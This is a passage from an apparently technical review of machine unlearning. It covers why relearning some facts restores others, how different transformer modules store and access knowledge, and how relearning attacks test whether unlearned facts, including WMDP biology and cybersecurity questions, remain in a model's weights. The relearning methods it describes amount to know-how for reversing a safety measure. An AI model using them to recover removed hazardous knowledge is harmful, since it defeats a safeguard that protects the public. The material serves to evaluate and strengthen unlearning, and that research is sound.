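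$$\tfrac12\big[(u+m)\cdot x\big]^2 + \tfrac12\big[(u-m)\cdot x\big]^2 = (u\cdot x)^2 + (m\cdot x)^2,$$

which is never less than the final error, $(u \cdot x)^2$. So whenever relearning makes things worse from one starting point, it improves them from the mirror-image point by at least as much.

The second theorem gives the size of the gain. In general, the expected reduction in squared error for each item that the network did not relearn is

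$$\frac{n_2}{n^2}\; E\lVert x\rVert^2\; E\lVert v\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is an input and $v$ is the noise. Stone and Jupp then take inputs whose entries have variance 1, and noise of length 1, and the expression becomes simply $n_2/n$. Each relearned item corrects the weights in one more direction. The noise is spread evenly over $n$ directions, so $n_2$ items remove a share $n_2/n$ of it. The expected error per item was 1 before relearning, so $n_2/n$ is also the share of the error that disappears.

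If the network relearns 90 of 100 items, the expected gain on each of the other ten is 0.90 with 100 weights but only 0.09 with 1,000. The larger network has 900 weight directions that don't help store these items. The noise disturbs those directions too, and relearning can't correct them. Stone and Jupp took this as a reason the brain might prune unused connections.

According to the third theorem, the probability of a gain approaches 1 as the network grows, if the numbers of relearned and tested items are fixed fractions of $n$. With 100 weights and 50 items in each group, the paper's lower bound on this probability is already about 90%. In 1,000 simulated runs with that design, the average gain was about 0.5, as the formula predicts. The average was also about 0.5 with two weights and two items, but individual results varied much more and the error often rose.

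These gains, called recovery, depend on the network having learned the items before. This distinguishes them from generalization, in which a network answers correctly because it has picked up a rule that covers the new case. Paul Atkins and Jaap Murre separated the two in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998). In networks with hidden units, they found recovery even where there was no generalization, and more recovery when the weights moved further back toward the values they had after the original learning. They did not find this in networks without hidden units, but Stone and Jupp's proof shows that such networks can also recover items if they have enough weights. When there are more items than weights, each group of items may determine the weights almost completely by itself, in which case relearning one group helps the other whether or not the network ever learned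 that other group.

Deeb and Roger's choice of unrelated facts guards against the same confusion, so what they measured is mostly recovery in Atkins and Murre's sense.

### Learning something unrelated

A network can sometimes improve on old items without relearning any of them. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, found that training on a completely new task usually improves performance on a half-forgotten one, at least briefly. They taught a network of the same size as Hinton and Plaut's 100 random pairs, then damaged that knowledge by training on five new pairs. Next, they trained it on five more new pairs and measured its performance on the original 100. They repeated this 380 times with different combinations of new pairs. Performance on the original task had improved in 63.4% of runs after the first pass, but in fewer than half after the fifth. When they damaged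 the network with random noise instead, performance had improved in 65.3% of runs after the first pass, and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes.

Harvey and Stone offered a geometrical explanation. Call the original weights A, the damaged weights B, and the weights that solve the new task C. The move from B to C is the sum of the move from B to A and the move from A to C. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the move from A to C does little to cancel the move from B to A, and a straight path from B to C begins by getting closer to A. If C is 1.41 times as far from A as B is, the path fails to approach A from 25% of starting points in two dimensions, 15% in three and under 1% in ten.

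The network had about 2,000 weights, so this argument predicts improvement almost every time, far more often than the observed 63%. Harvey and Stone pointed out that training does not follow a straight line and that many different sets of weights solve the new task, so the network may go to the nearest solution rather than to a fixed point C. Stone and Jupp's fourth theorem allows for this in the linear case. New items correct the noise as well as old ones do, but they also pull the weights toward new targets, which adds error. On average, learning new items therefore restores less than relearning old ones. Stone had also made this comparison in people relearning a scrambled keyboard.

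Language models can show a related effect. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) describes models that train on the same documents in a fixed, repeating order. The loss on a document rises after training moves on to others, then starts to fall before the document appears again. Only large networks showed this early recovery. The fixed order gives training a structure that random shuffling would not, so this is not a pure case of unrelated learning.

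### When forgetting shrinks the weights

The theorems so far assume noise that is unrelated to what the network learned. Stone and Jupp (2008) changed only this assumption in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*. They modeled forgetting as multiplying every weight by the same factor $r$, for instance 0.5, and proved that relearning some items then makes performance on the others worse on average.

The pair of items from before shows how. Keep the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let each target be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Halving the weights halves both outputs, so the second item produces half of its target and its squared error is 0.25. Relearning the first item restores $w_a$, which adds 0.6 times half of the first target to the second output. There are two cases:

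| Targets | Original weights | Second output after halving | Second output after relearning the first item | Final squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 1 and −1 | (1, −2) | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.64 |

The other two sign combinations mirror these. The average error has risen from 0.25 to 0.34.

In the second case, the network needed a large negative $w_b$ to stop $w_a$ from giving the wrong answer on the second item. Halving the weights kept the two in proportion. Relearning the first item restored $w_a$ to full strength but left $w_b$ at half, so $w_b could no longer compensate. The weights moved closer to their original values, from a distance of 1.12 to 1, but the answer on the second item got worse. For the same reason, it's risky to judge unlearning by how far the weights have moved. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this objection for language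 models, where total distance doesn't distinguish an update aimed at the forget set from a random one.

With shrinking weights, the expected harm from relearning grows with the square of $1 - r$. Stone and Jupp checked this on networks with 100 weights that learned 100 items and then relearned 50. They predicted that relearning would add about $(1-r)^2$ to the squared error on each remaining item. If the weights are halved, relearning should therefore double that error, from 0.25 to about 0.50.

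This result depends heavily on the proof's assumption that the targets of the tested items are random, with positive and negative values equally likely, whatever the relearned items are. If similar inputs tended to have similar targets, the first row of the table would be more common than the second, and relearning could help. Part of that benefit would be generalization. In language models, many facts are related in this way.

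### What kind of forgetting is unlearning?

Deeb and Roger saw most of the held-out knowledge return after relearning, far more than the formula $n_2/n$ predicts for a language model. A model has billions of weights, and a relearning experiment uses perhaps a few hundred facts. If unlearning were isotropic noise, relearning those facts would correct a negligible share of it, so unlearning must change the weights in a quite different way.

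Unlearning by gradient steps changes each layer along the activations that enter it, as the formula for $\Delta W$ from Sondej and colleagues shows. *Unmerge* (2026) uses this to estimate what fine-tuning on the forget set contributed to a layer's weights from the inputs that the forget set produces there. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analyzed gradient ascent on a single item in linear regression. They found that the excess error on another item, compared with retraining without the deleted one, is proportional to the square of the overlap between the two inputs, apart from a term that vanishes with more data. They saw a similar pattern in image classifiers, where unlearning the digit 9 reduced accuracy most on the digits that the network represented most like a 9.

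The same two items make it possible to compare a gradient step with noise and decay. Suppose one small unlearning step pushes each output away from its target by subtracting 0.1 times the input times the target, for both items at once:

$$v = -0.1\,(d_1 x_1 + d_2 x_2).$$

If the targets agree, the two pushes reinforce each other and the second output is off by 0.16. If they disagree, the pushes partly cancel and it is off by only 0.04. Averaged over the two cases, the squared error is 0.0136. Relearning the first item reduces the error to 0.064 in either case, or 0.0041 when squared. This removes 70% of the average squared error, compared with 36% after random noise, because the step did most of its damage along the direction the two inputs share, and relearning either item repairs that direction.

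If the unlearning continues until both outputs are zero, relearning the first item makes the second worse, raising its average error from 1 to 1.36. With two items and two weights, both weights must then be zero too, exactly as if they had decayed completely, so nothing of the old solution is left to recover. The same unlearning method can therefore cause very reversible damage early on but have the same effect as complete decay if it continues.

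Dolgova and Stich found a similar split when they analysed unlearning with random labels, which trains a classifier to give random answers on the forget set. The effect on other items has two parts, a general shrinkage caused by a penalty on large weights and a disturbance that comes from their overlap with the forget set. In practice people stop training after a few epochs, when the disturbance usually matters more. If training continued to convergence, the expected scores would drift toward zero. Training on the retain set as well would restore the right predictions for its items, but predictions for nearby items outside it could still be wrong because of what those items share with the forget set.

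Unlearning changes the weights along the forget set's own inputs, but this alone doesn't explain recovery in very large networks. If one small unlearning step is applied to 100 items with independent random inputs and targets, relearning 90 of them in a linear network with 100 weights removes, on average, 99% of the error on the other ten. With 1,000 weights, it removes 24%, compared with 9% for noise. The share removed by relearning keeps falling as the network grows, because random inputs overlap less in a larger space and the step damages each item mostly through its own input. For a few hundred facts to restore others in a language model, their activations have to overlap much more than random vectors would.

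They do, according to Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, a few directions accounted for most of the variation in the MLP activations on the forget set. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these directions, and relearning reversed the change there, often by more than 90%. Using a linear approximation of the network, Xiao and colleagues estimate the share of the change that relearning reverses in direction $k$ as

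$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations in that direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If relearning has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 21% in a direction with a tenth of the variance. The estimate assumes that the relearn set has the same main directions as the forget set, which is likely when both cover the same subject. Overlap can also take a more extreme form, in which one shift shared by every item hides them all, as Palit and colleagues found.

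These proofs all concern linear networks or linear approximations, but transformers are nonlinear. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested recovery in small nonlinear networks. They trained two-layer networks to recognize whether an input satisfies any of several logical clauses, such as "variables 3, 7, 9 and 0 are all true". The first-layer weights show which clauses a network has learned. They made the network fail on one clause, then trained it only on examples of the other clauses. They counted the missing clause as recovered when the network detected 80% of that clause's examples.

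After unlearning by gradient ascent, the missing clause came back within 60 epochs in 46% of runs, although it shared no variables with the clauses in training. With a method that subtracts the weight change learned from the unwanted data, it came back in 83%. Neither method changed the clause's pattern of weights much. In a third group, Kodama and colleagues trained a student network to imitate the original on the other clauses alone. That network did not have the old pattern, and the clause never returned unless they trained the network on it.

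They also asked whether the recovery might be an accident, caused by further training randomly disturbing weights that unlearning had changed only shallowly. Random disturbance should have moved the weights in many directions, but usually 96% or more of the movement was along the line of the original unlearning. This is good evidence against random drift, but weaker evidence that training on other clauses specifically rebuilds the missing one. The measure covers only the few weights that connect one neuron to the variables of one clause. Those variables all play the same role, so unlearning and later training may each tend to raise or lower their weights together, which would put both changes on the same line anyway.

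## Which parts of a transformer learn quickly and which hold knowledge

Hinton and Plaut designed their network so that every connection had a fast weight and a slow one. An ordinary transformer has no such split, so applying complementary learning systems theory to it requires deciding which parts count as fast and which as slow. Researchers have proposed three main divisions, between the context window and the weights, between a small adapter and the base model, and between different kinds of modules. Each division implies a different place where a fact is safe from later training, and so a different part of the system that unlearning would have to change.

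### Context and weights

A model can use a fact after reading it once in its context window, without changing its weights. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) assigns attention an update frequency of infinity, because attention responds to every new token, and the MLP layers a frequency of zero once training ends. The paper compares a deployed model to a patient with amnesia like HM's, because nothing the model reads becomes a lasting memory. The infinite frequency applies only to attention's activations. The QK and VO projections that produce them are weights, which are as fixed as the MLP layers during use.

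A program can save text from one session and put it back into the context later. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that this does not change the model. However many notes an agent accumulates, its weights at time $t$ still equal its initial weights ($\theta_t = \theta_0$), and without the notes it is no more competent than when it started.

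*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) turns this division into a training method called Fast-Slow Training. The slow component is the model's weights, which reinforcement learning adjusts to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The fast component is a set of four or eight prompts. A second language model reads the first model's attempts at a task, comments on what went wrong and proposes better prompts. The method revises the prompts after every six weight updates.

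Tiwari and colleagues compared Fast-Slow Training with reinforcement learning alone, mostly using Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Fast-Slow Training matched the best accuracy of reinforcement learning in a third of the steps on two tasks, predicting a program's output and checking claims against several documents. On mathematics, reinforcement learning needed 1.4 times as many steps as Fast-Slow Training. According to curves fitted to the results, Fast-Slow Training also levelled off higher, at 47.4% against 43.0% on program outputs, 49.2% against 46.4% on mathematics and 25.0% against 17.3% on claims. The prompts adapted to the task first, and on an artificial path-finding problem reward began to rise after about 50 steps, compared with about 250 for reinforcement learning alone.

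Because the prompts supplied part of the improvement, the weights had less to learn. At equal reward, the trained model's output probabilities were up to 70% closer to the original model's, measured by KL divergence. The model also remained better at learning new tasks. A model first trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning learned almost nothing about checking claims in 400 further steps, while one first trained with Fast-Slow Training did nearly as well as a model with no earlier training. In another run, where the task changed every 200 steps, reinforcement learning raised accuracy in the program-output stage only from 18.5% to 21.1%, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8%.

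These results are good for continued learning, but they are weaker evidence about forgetting. A small change in output probabilities is an indirect sign that old abilities have survived. The two methods scored about the same on benchmarks outside the training task.

Much of what the prompts contributed never reached the weights. On the claim-checking task, the trained weights scored 21.2% with the evolved prompts and 11.6% with the original prompt, while the original weights scored 10.6% with the evolved prompts. On mathematics, however, nearly all the gain was in the weights. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a simple way of training the prompts' effect into the weights, but its performance levelled off below the full method's. The prompts, which are the fast component here, learn within a few steps and last as long as someone keeps the text, but the method has no reliable way to consolidate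 what they learn into the weights.

### The same fact in context and in the weights

A model can use a fact in more ways when the fact is in its context than when it learned the fact in training. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can say whom Plato taught but often fails when asked who taught Aristotle. With the sentence in its context, it answers both questions. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that training on text stores information in a form tied to the training task, and that information with no use in that task is hard to retrieve later. James McClelland, who co-wrote the 1995 theory, also co-wrote this paper.

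In one experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer on invented codes. Each codebook paired 40 input symbols with outputs from a set of 128, and the training documents either listed a codebook's pairs or used them to encode a string. For some codebooks, the researchers left certain pairs out of all the encoding examples but kept them in the lists. The trained transformer could recite those lists, and it could encode with the held-out pairs if the list was in its context. Without the list in context, it scored close to zero on strings made of those pairs.

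The model solved most of the problems it had failed when a relevant training document was put back into its context, mixed with a few irrelevant ones. This worked well only if the training data also contained documents that taught the model to use its context. Without them, accuracy was about 6% on the codebooks and about 12% on a similar test with reversed relations.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus does more than learn quickly. Recalling a whole episode also lets the rest of the system use details it had no reason to learn at the time. In the codebook experiment, the model held the pairs in its weights but failed every question that needed them in a new form, so a wrong answer after unlearning is weak evidence that the fact is gone.

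Weights do better when the task is to combine many experiences. Xu and colleagues consider a rule that combines any two of $k$ concepts, and a frozen model that looks up past examples. Suppose it answers correctly whenever it has the exact pair on file, and otherwise with accuracy at most $\bar\alpha$. To reach an overall accuracy of $1-\delta$, it needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{1-\delta-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\binom{k}{2}$$

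stored examples. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets half of the unfamiliar ones right and the target is 90%, it must store 3,960. A learner that changes its weights may need far fewer, provided the rule is simple enough to pick up from examples. The gap disappears if the frozen model can work out the rule from the examples in its context, which capable models often can.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) uses the comparison between context and the hippocampus to explain human behaviour. It proposes that people follow rules they can state by holding them in context, with help from the hippocampus, while unspoken norms come to be stored in the neocortex through experience. The analogy is from language models to people, so it adds no evidence about transformers.

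### Blocks with several speeds

Behrouz and colleagues propose to close the gap between context and weights by building intermediate speeds into the network. They replace the MLP layer with a chain of MLP blocks and let each block $\ell$ change its weights once every $C_\ell$ steps, using the gradients it has gathered since its last change:

$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \eta_\ell \sum_{i=t-C_\ell}^{t} \nabla L_i.$$

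A block with $C_\ell = 10$ updates every 10 steps, so it changes 100 times over 1,000 steps, while a block with $C_\ell = 1{,}000$ changes once. An ordinary transformer is the special case with a single block that never changes during use.

The fast blocks adapt and forget quickly. If new learning overwrites something in one of them, a slower block may still hold it. In some versions of the design, training links the starting weights of all the blocks, so knowledge can pass from a slow block back to a fast one. Behrouz and colleagues present this as protection against forgetting. It would presumably also make unlearning harder, because a fact removed from the fast blocks could come back from a slow one without any further training on that subject.

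### Adapters and base weights

In *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026) compare the pretrained network to the neocortex and each low-rank adapter to the trace of a single event in the hippocampus. They trained adapters to make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 600-token stories exactly. Each adapter had rank 2 and changed only one matrix, at the output of the last MLP layer. In one set of simulations, the adapter had 4,400 trainable parameters, about seven for each token of the story.

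The adapter could be so small because the pretrained weights already predicted many of the story's tokens and ranked others near the top, so it only had to correct the remaining mistakes. An adapter could store three to five tokens for each output dimension it used when it built on the base model's predictions, compared with about 0.8 without them. The right token's margin over the others also rose from about 0.0002 to 0.22, which made recall far more robust when the model sampled its output at random. Across 104 stories, how predictable a story was to the base model explained 60% of the variation in this margin. Similarly, the trout in McClelland's simulation was easy to learn because it fit what the network already knew.

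An adapter of this kind is a list of corrections to a particular base model. If further training changes the base, the corrections may no longer fit. McClelland and colleagues suggested that something similar happens to hippocampal traces from infancy.

*Latent-LoRA* (2026) describes a system that saves a separate adapter for each task and never modifies it again, so later tasks can't overwrite it. The remaining difficulty is choosing the right adapter. If a system adds up the outputs of several adapters, one task's adapter can distort the answers on another, causing forgetting even though the saved weights haven't changed. Stepanyants and colleagues cite a system by Xu Pan and others that gives each episode its own adapter and uses a gate to activate the one that best fits the current cue. In their own experiments, a model that strayed from the stored story went on to produce incoherent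 text.

One possible counterpart to consolidation is merging the adapter permanently into the base weights. The model can then recall the story without a separate adapter. But the merged model computes exactly what the base and adapter computed together, including the interference, so merging can't make the memory more resistant to later training. Merging is a single addition to the weights and doesn't interleave the new memory with old ones, as replay does.

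*Modeling Rapid Contextual Learning in the Visual Cortex* (Li, Wang and Lee, 2025) assigns the roles differently, treating adapters as fast weights on top of frozen attention projections in an image model. The model was trained for 100 passes over a handful of images, and the effects of familiarity were stronger with adapters than without. The layers around the frozen projections also kept training, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the adapters did.

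Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, call the adapter the slow store and retrieved text the fast one. Their system reads a user's conversations one after another and keeps a summary $Q$ of fixed size. After conversation $t$ it updates the summary with new information $x_t$:

$$Q_t = \text{LN}\big((1-g_t)\,Q_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t\big).$$

LN is a normalization step. The rest of the formula is the running average used earlier to illustrate the brain theory, except that the learning rate $g_t$ is itself learned and differs between parts of the summary. A separate network then converts the summary into an adapter in one forward pass, with no gradient steps, and the base weights never change. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, Gemma-2-2B answered 21.9% correctly with the adapter alone, 40.6% with retrieved text alone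 and 47.7% with both. Most of the usable memory is therefore in the text, though the adapter adds some.

A third arrangement puts both roles inside the adapter. In *Continual Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Program Memory* (2026), a router combines small components to suit each input, and these combinations serve as fast memory. A consolidation step then compresses them into the adapter's persistent weights.

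So an adapter can be the fast store, the slow store or both, depending on what a designer compares it with. Its learning speed depends on the procedure that produces it, which took 100 passes over the data in one case and a single forward pass in another. How long it lasts depends on whether anyone trains it again. Its low-rank structure alone doesn't determine its speed or how long it lasts.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

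The third division is within the base weights, between MLP layers and attention heads. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as key-value memories, in which the pattern detectors in $W_{\text{in}}$ are the keys and the rows of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the values. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which garbles the subject of a prompt, then restores the original activations one place at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. For factual questions, MLP layers in the middle of the network mattered most. Meng's group then changed individual facts in the model by editing such layers. Later work by Geva and others found that attention heads extract the facts that MLP layers store.

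Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the location of a fact according to causal tracing doesn't predict which MLP layer is best to edit to change that fact. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a change in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. An edit can therefore succeed while the original fact stays where it was.

These studies mostly examined finished models, but Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, asked what happens to stored knowledge when training changes only one kind of module. They distinguish declarative memory (knowing that something is so) from procedural memory (knowing how to do something). This distinction explains why patients with amnesia can still learn skills. It differs from the division between hippocampus and neocortex, which both serve declarative memory.

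### A testbed that counts memory in bits

Peng and colleagues trained a transformer with 25 million parameters from scratch on two kinds of task. For declarative memory, it learned random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Nothing in such a sequence helps to predict the rest, so a model can only get it right by having stored it. They measured the amount stored as

$$\text{mem} = \sum_x \max\Big\{0,\ (L-1)\log_2 V + \sum_{t=2}^{L} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big\},$$

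where $L$ is the length of the sequence, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p$ is the probability the model gives to each correct token. A model that guesses evenly scores zero. A model that is certain of every token scores 63 × 11 = 693 bits for one sequence, and a model that gives each correct token a probability of one half scores 630.

The procedural task was breadth-first search, a method of exploring a graph (a network of connected points) level by level. Each prompt described a new graph of 32 points, and the model had to write out every step of the search in order. An answer counted as correct only if the whole answer was correct.

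In the first stage, Peng and colleagues trained all the weights on 196,000 random sequences and breadth-first search together. The model reached 93.25% on new graphs. It stored about 90 million of the roughly 136 million bits in the sequences, which filled its capacity of 3.60 bits per parameter.

In the second stage, Peng and colleagues trained only one kind of module and froze everything else. The model had to learn either depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before trying another, or a new set of random sequences. QK and VO have 4.2 million parameters each and the MLP layers have 15.7 million, so they also trained a random subset of MLP weights about as large as QK. The table shows how well each part learned and how much of its older knowledge the model kept.

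| Part trained | Accuracy on depth-first search | Old sequences kept after learning it | New sequences learned, in bits per trained parameter | Accuracy per token on breadth-first search afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | about 91% | 54% | 1.54 | 23% |
| VO | about 91% | 19% | 2.30 | almost 0% |
| All MLP weights | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 | 49% |
| Size-matched MLP subset | about 86% | 39% | 2.70 | 60% |

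Attention learned the procedure slightly better than the full MLP and clearly better than the size-matched subset, while the MLP layers were better at storing sequences. Which module learns fastest depends on the task.

How well a module learns doesn't determine how much the model retains. QK and VO learned depth-first search equally well, but training QK preserved nearly three times as much of the old memory. Training VO on new sequences also did more harm to old ones than training the MLP layers, even though VO stored the new sequences less well. Training any of the modules on new sequences left the model unable to complete a single breadth-first search. The last column shows only how often it chose the right next token when given the correct steps so far.

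Peng and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they repeated the experiments with half as much data as they estimated the model could store, an amount the MLP layers could have held alone. This suggests that the pattern didn't arise just because a full memory forced every module to store sequences.

### Storage and access

To find out why VO matters so much, Peng and colleagues reset one module to random values and retrained the whole model. An ability should come back quickly if the rest of the network still holds it. The model relearned breadth-first search fastest after they reset the MLP layers, followed by VO, then QK, and finally all of attention. This implies that the model carries out the search mainly in attention.

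For stored sequences, they used a stricter test. They trained a model only on random sequences, reset one module, retrained the model on 10% of the sequences and measured its memory of the other 90%. Deeb and Roger's experiment on held-out recovery follows the same logic, but here the location of the damage is known, so any memory of the other 90% that returns must have survived in the modules they didn't reset.

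When the sequences filled 75% of what QK alone could hold, 42% of the held-out memory came back after resetting QK, 35% after resetting VO, and none after resetting the MLP layers. Attention had room for all of these sequences, but the model had evidently stored them in the MLP layers. QK and VO provided access to them, and a small sample of old data was enough to rebuild part of that access.

Recovery was much weaker at heavier loads. With enough sequences to fill 75% of the MLP layers, only 3% came back after resetting QK and 5% after resetting VO. When the model was full, about 1.8% came back. In that case, 0.26% also came back after resetting the MLP layers, which suggests that attention stores some of the sequences when the MLP layers are full. These are the highest values reached during retraining. With further retraining, the model overfitted the 10% it was retrained on and lost the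 rest.

A second experiment supports the same account in the full model. Peng and colleagues mixed 1% of the old sequences into the training on depth-first search. Training VO then preserved 76% of the old memory, up from 19%, while training QK preserved 80% and training the MLP layers preserved 56%. A little old data protects access better than storage. But the old data was present throughout, so the experiment shows that it can prevent forgetting. Relearning has to reverse forgetting that has already happened. The reset experiment is closer to relearning, and recovery there was partial even under the lightest load.

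Changing VO may do more damage than changing QK because VO supplies the content that attention passes to the MLP layers. The MLP keys then have to match different vectors, so a key can fail to match even though the fact stored with it is intact. Peng and colleagues allow for this kind of explanation, but they also allow that training on depth-first search may happen to disturb VO more.

### The same comparison in a pretrained model

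Peng and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, on real tasks. They trained one kind of module at a time to predict the output of a program, then measured what share of the factual questions the model had answered before it could still answer. Training QK reached 29.4% on programs and kept 67.2% of the facts. Training VO reached a similar 29.2% but kept only 33.0%. Training the MLP layers reached 21.1% and kept 6.8%, and training all these modules together kept 4.6%. The order of retention was the same on two other tasks, converting dialogues into software commands and answering from a passage that contradicts what the model has learned.

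Next they taught the model about 15,000 new facts. Training the MLP layers brought recall to 92.2%, compared with 30.0% for VO and 1.0% for QK. It did little harm to two of the three procedural skills but more to the third, answering from a contradictory passage, perhaps because the new facts compete with the text.

Training the MLP layers did more harm than training VO in Qwen, whereas training VO did the most harm in the small model. Peng and colleagues suggest that real tasks still use stored facts and so help maintain access to them, much as the 1% of old sequences did, but they did not test this directly. The MLP layers are also by far the largest module in Qwen, and these runs had no size-matched control. In the small model, training a subset of the MLP weights preserved 39% of the old sequences, compared with 28% when all of them were trained, so size may explain part of the loss.

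In Qwen, the parts that learn facts better also lose more of them. The MLP layers learn facts best and lose the most, QK learns almost none and loses the fewest, and VO is in between on both. The evidence in Qwen that ease of learning doesn't predict how much knowledge survives is therefore the comparison between QK and VO, which learned to predict programs equally well but kept very different amounts of factual knowledge. That comparison held in both models and is the firmest result.

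Peng and colleagues did not retrain Qwen to see whether the lost facts would return, so some of the 95% that disappeared after full training may still have been in the weights. Xu and colleagues cite research by Yao and others in which ordinary fine-tuning changed how attention retrieved stored knowledge but not the MLP units that held it. The base model was also weak, having answered only 535 of 11,313 questions from TriviaQA, one of the three question sets, so the retention figures describe the few facts it had learned best.

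### Is any part a durable store?

None of the three divisions identifies a part of the transformer where knowledge is safe from later training. Weights outlast the context window, and base weights can outlast an adapter, but in both cases the slow part lasts because nobody trains it. Even if a developer freezes the base weights, anyone with a copy can unfreeze them, and the Qwen results show how much knowledge a single round of training on an unrelated task can then remove.

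The division between attention and MLP layers is still the most useful one for unlearning, because it separates losing access to facts from losing the facts themselves. If training disturbs attention but not the MLP layers, the facts remain, and a small relearn set can restore some access to them. Relearning can recover little if training overwrites the MLP weights that hold the facts. An unlearning method that works mainly through attention should therefore be easy to reverse.

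A method can change MLP weights without changing the ones that store a fact. RMU changes only MLP weights, in three layers, and fine-tuning still reversed the unlearning. Those three layers pass their output to every later layer, so changing them can block access to facts stored there. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer doesn't settle where to intervene.

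## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge is still in the weights

When an unlearned model answers correctly after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have uncovered a fact that was still in the weights, or it may have taught the fact again. Only the first would mean the unlearning had failed. Leaving the test questions out of the fine-tuning data isn't enough to tell the two apart, because training on some questions can improve answers to others even in a model that was never trained on the subject.

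A relearning test can count newly learned patterns as recovered knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, using TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about the fictional authors beforehand. They attribute the gain to accidental regularities in the benchmark, but a relearning test on TOFU would count all of it as recovered knowledge.

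Tests that search for a revealing input can also produce text that the model never learned. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined audits that optimize artificial input vectors until the model produces the unlearned text. These audits extracted the text from base, fine-tuned and unlearned models. A single optimized vector could make a model output 150 random characters that were not in any training data. Extracting text this way therefore doesn't show that it was still in the weights.

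### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed their test to rule out re-teaching. They start from a definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure removes the answer if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The weights count as random here because a different answer in the training data would have produced different weights. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

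Computing this quantity directly would require many models trained on different versions of the same fact, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They retrain the model on a random part of the unlearned facts and test it on the rest, which can't be guessed from the first part. If unlearning blocked access to every fact in the same way, retraining on some should restore access to the others.

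High accuracy on the held-out part means that the weights must still contain information about the answers. For four-choice questions with equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

$$I \;\ge\; 2 - H(e) - e\log_2 3, \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e),$$

where $e$ is the error rate and the full answer is worth 2 bits. An accuracy of 60% implies at least 0.4 bits per question. An accuracy of 25% gives a lower bound of zero, which is compatible with removal but also with knowledge that the attack failed to reach.

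Deeb and Roger used four data sets. The first paired 20th-century events with their years. The second grouped MMLU's subjects into ten categories with little in common, so that retraining and testing could use different categories. The third contained biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, which they cut from 3,260 to 785 by removing near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill. The fourth consisted of invented people and their birth years, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning. They divided each set of facts into five parts of 157, retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They estimated that sampling error could shift a result by at most about 5.5 percentage points.

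The researchers unlearned the facts in Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, with RMU, and by training on sentences that stated wrong answers. They limited the loss of accuracy on the retain set to 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for testing, so a model that failed only on plain sentences would not count as having forgotten the facts.

Their main measure is the recovery rate:

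$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

After retraining, the unlearned model's accuracy was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, for all three sets of facts learned in pretraining and all three unlearning methods. Retraining the original model too corrects for any general benefit of retraining, such as practice with the format.

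The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 65% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores about 57%. But a model that only guesses would score 25%, a recovery rate of 38%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model in this example still recovers about 80% of the knowledge.

The need to protect other knowledge might have limited the unlearning. To check this, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. Retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the forgotten years.

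They also checked that the test works when the knowledge is certain to still be there. They fine-tuned only the first half of a model's layers on the invented birthdays, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which could not erase anything from the first. Accuracy was then 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on others meant to be kept, so the unlearning had suppressed particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%.

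### Facts added by fine-tuning

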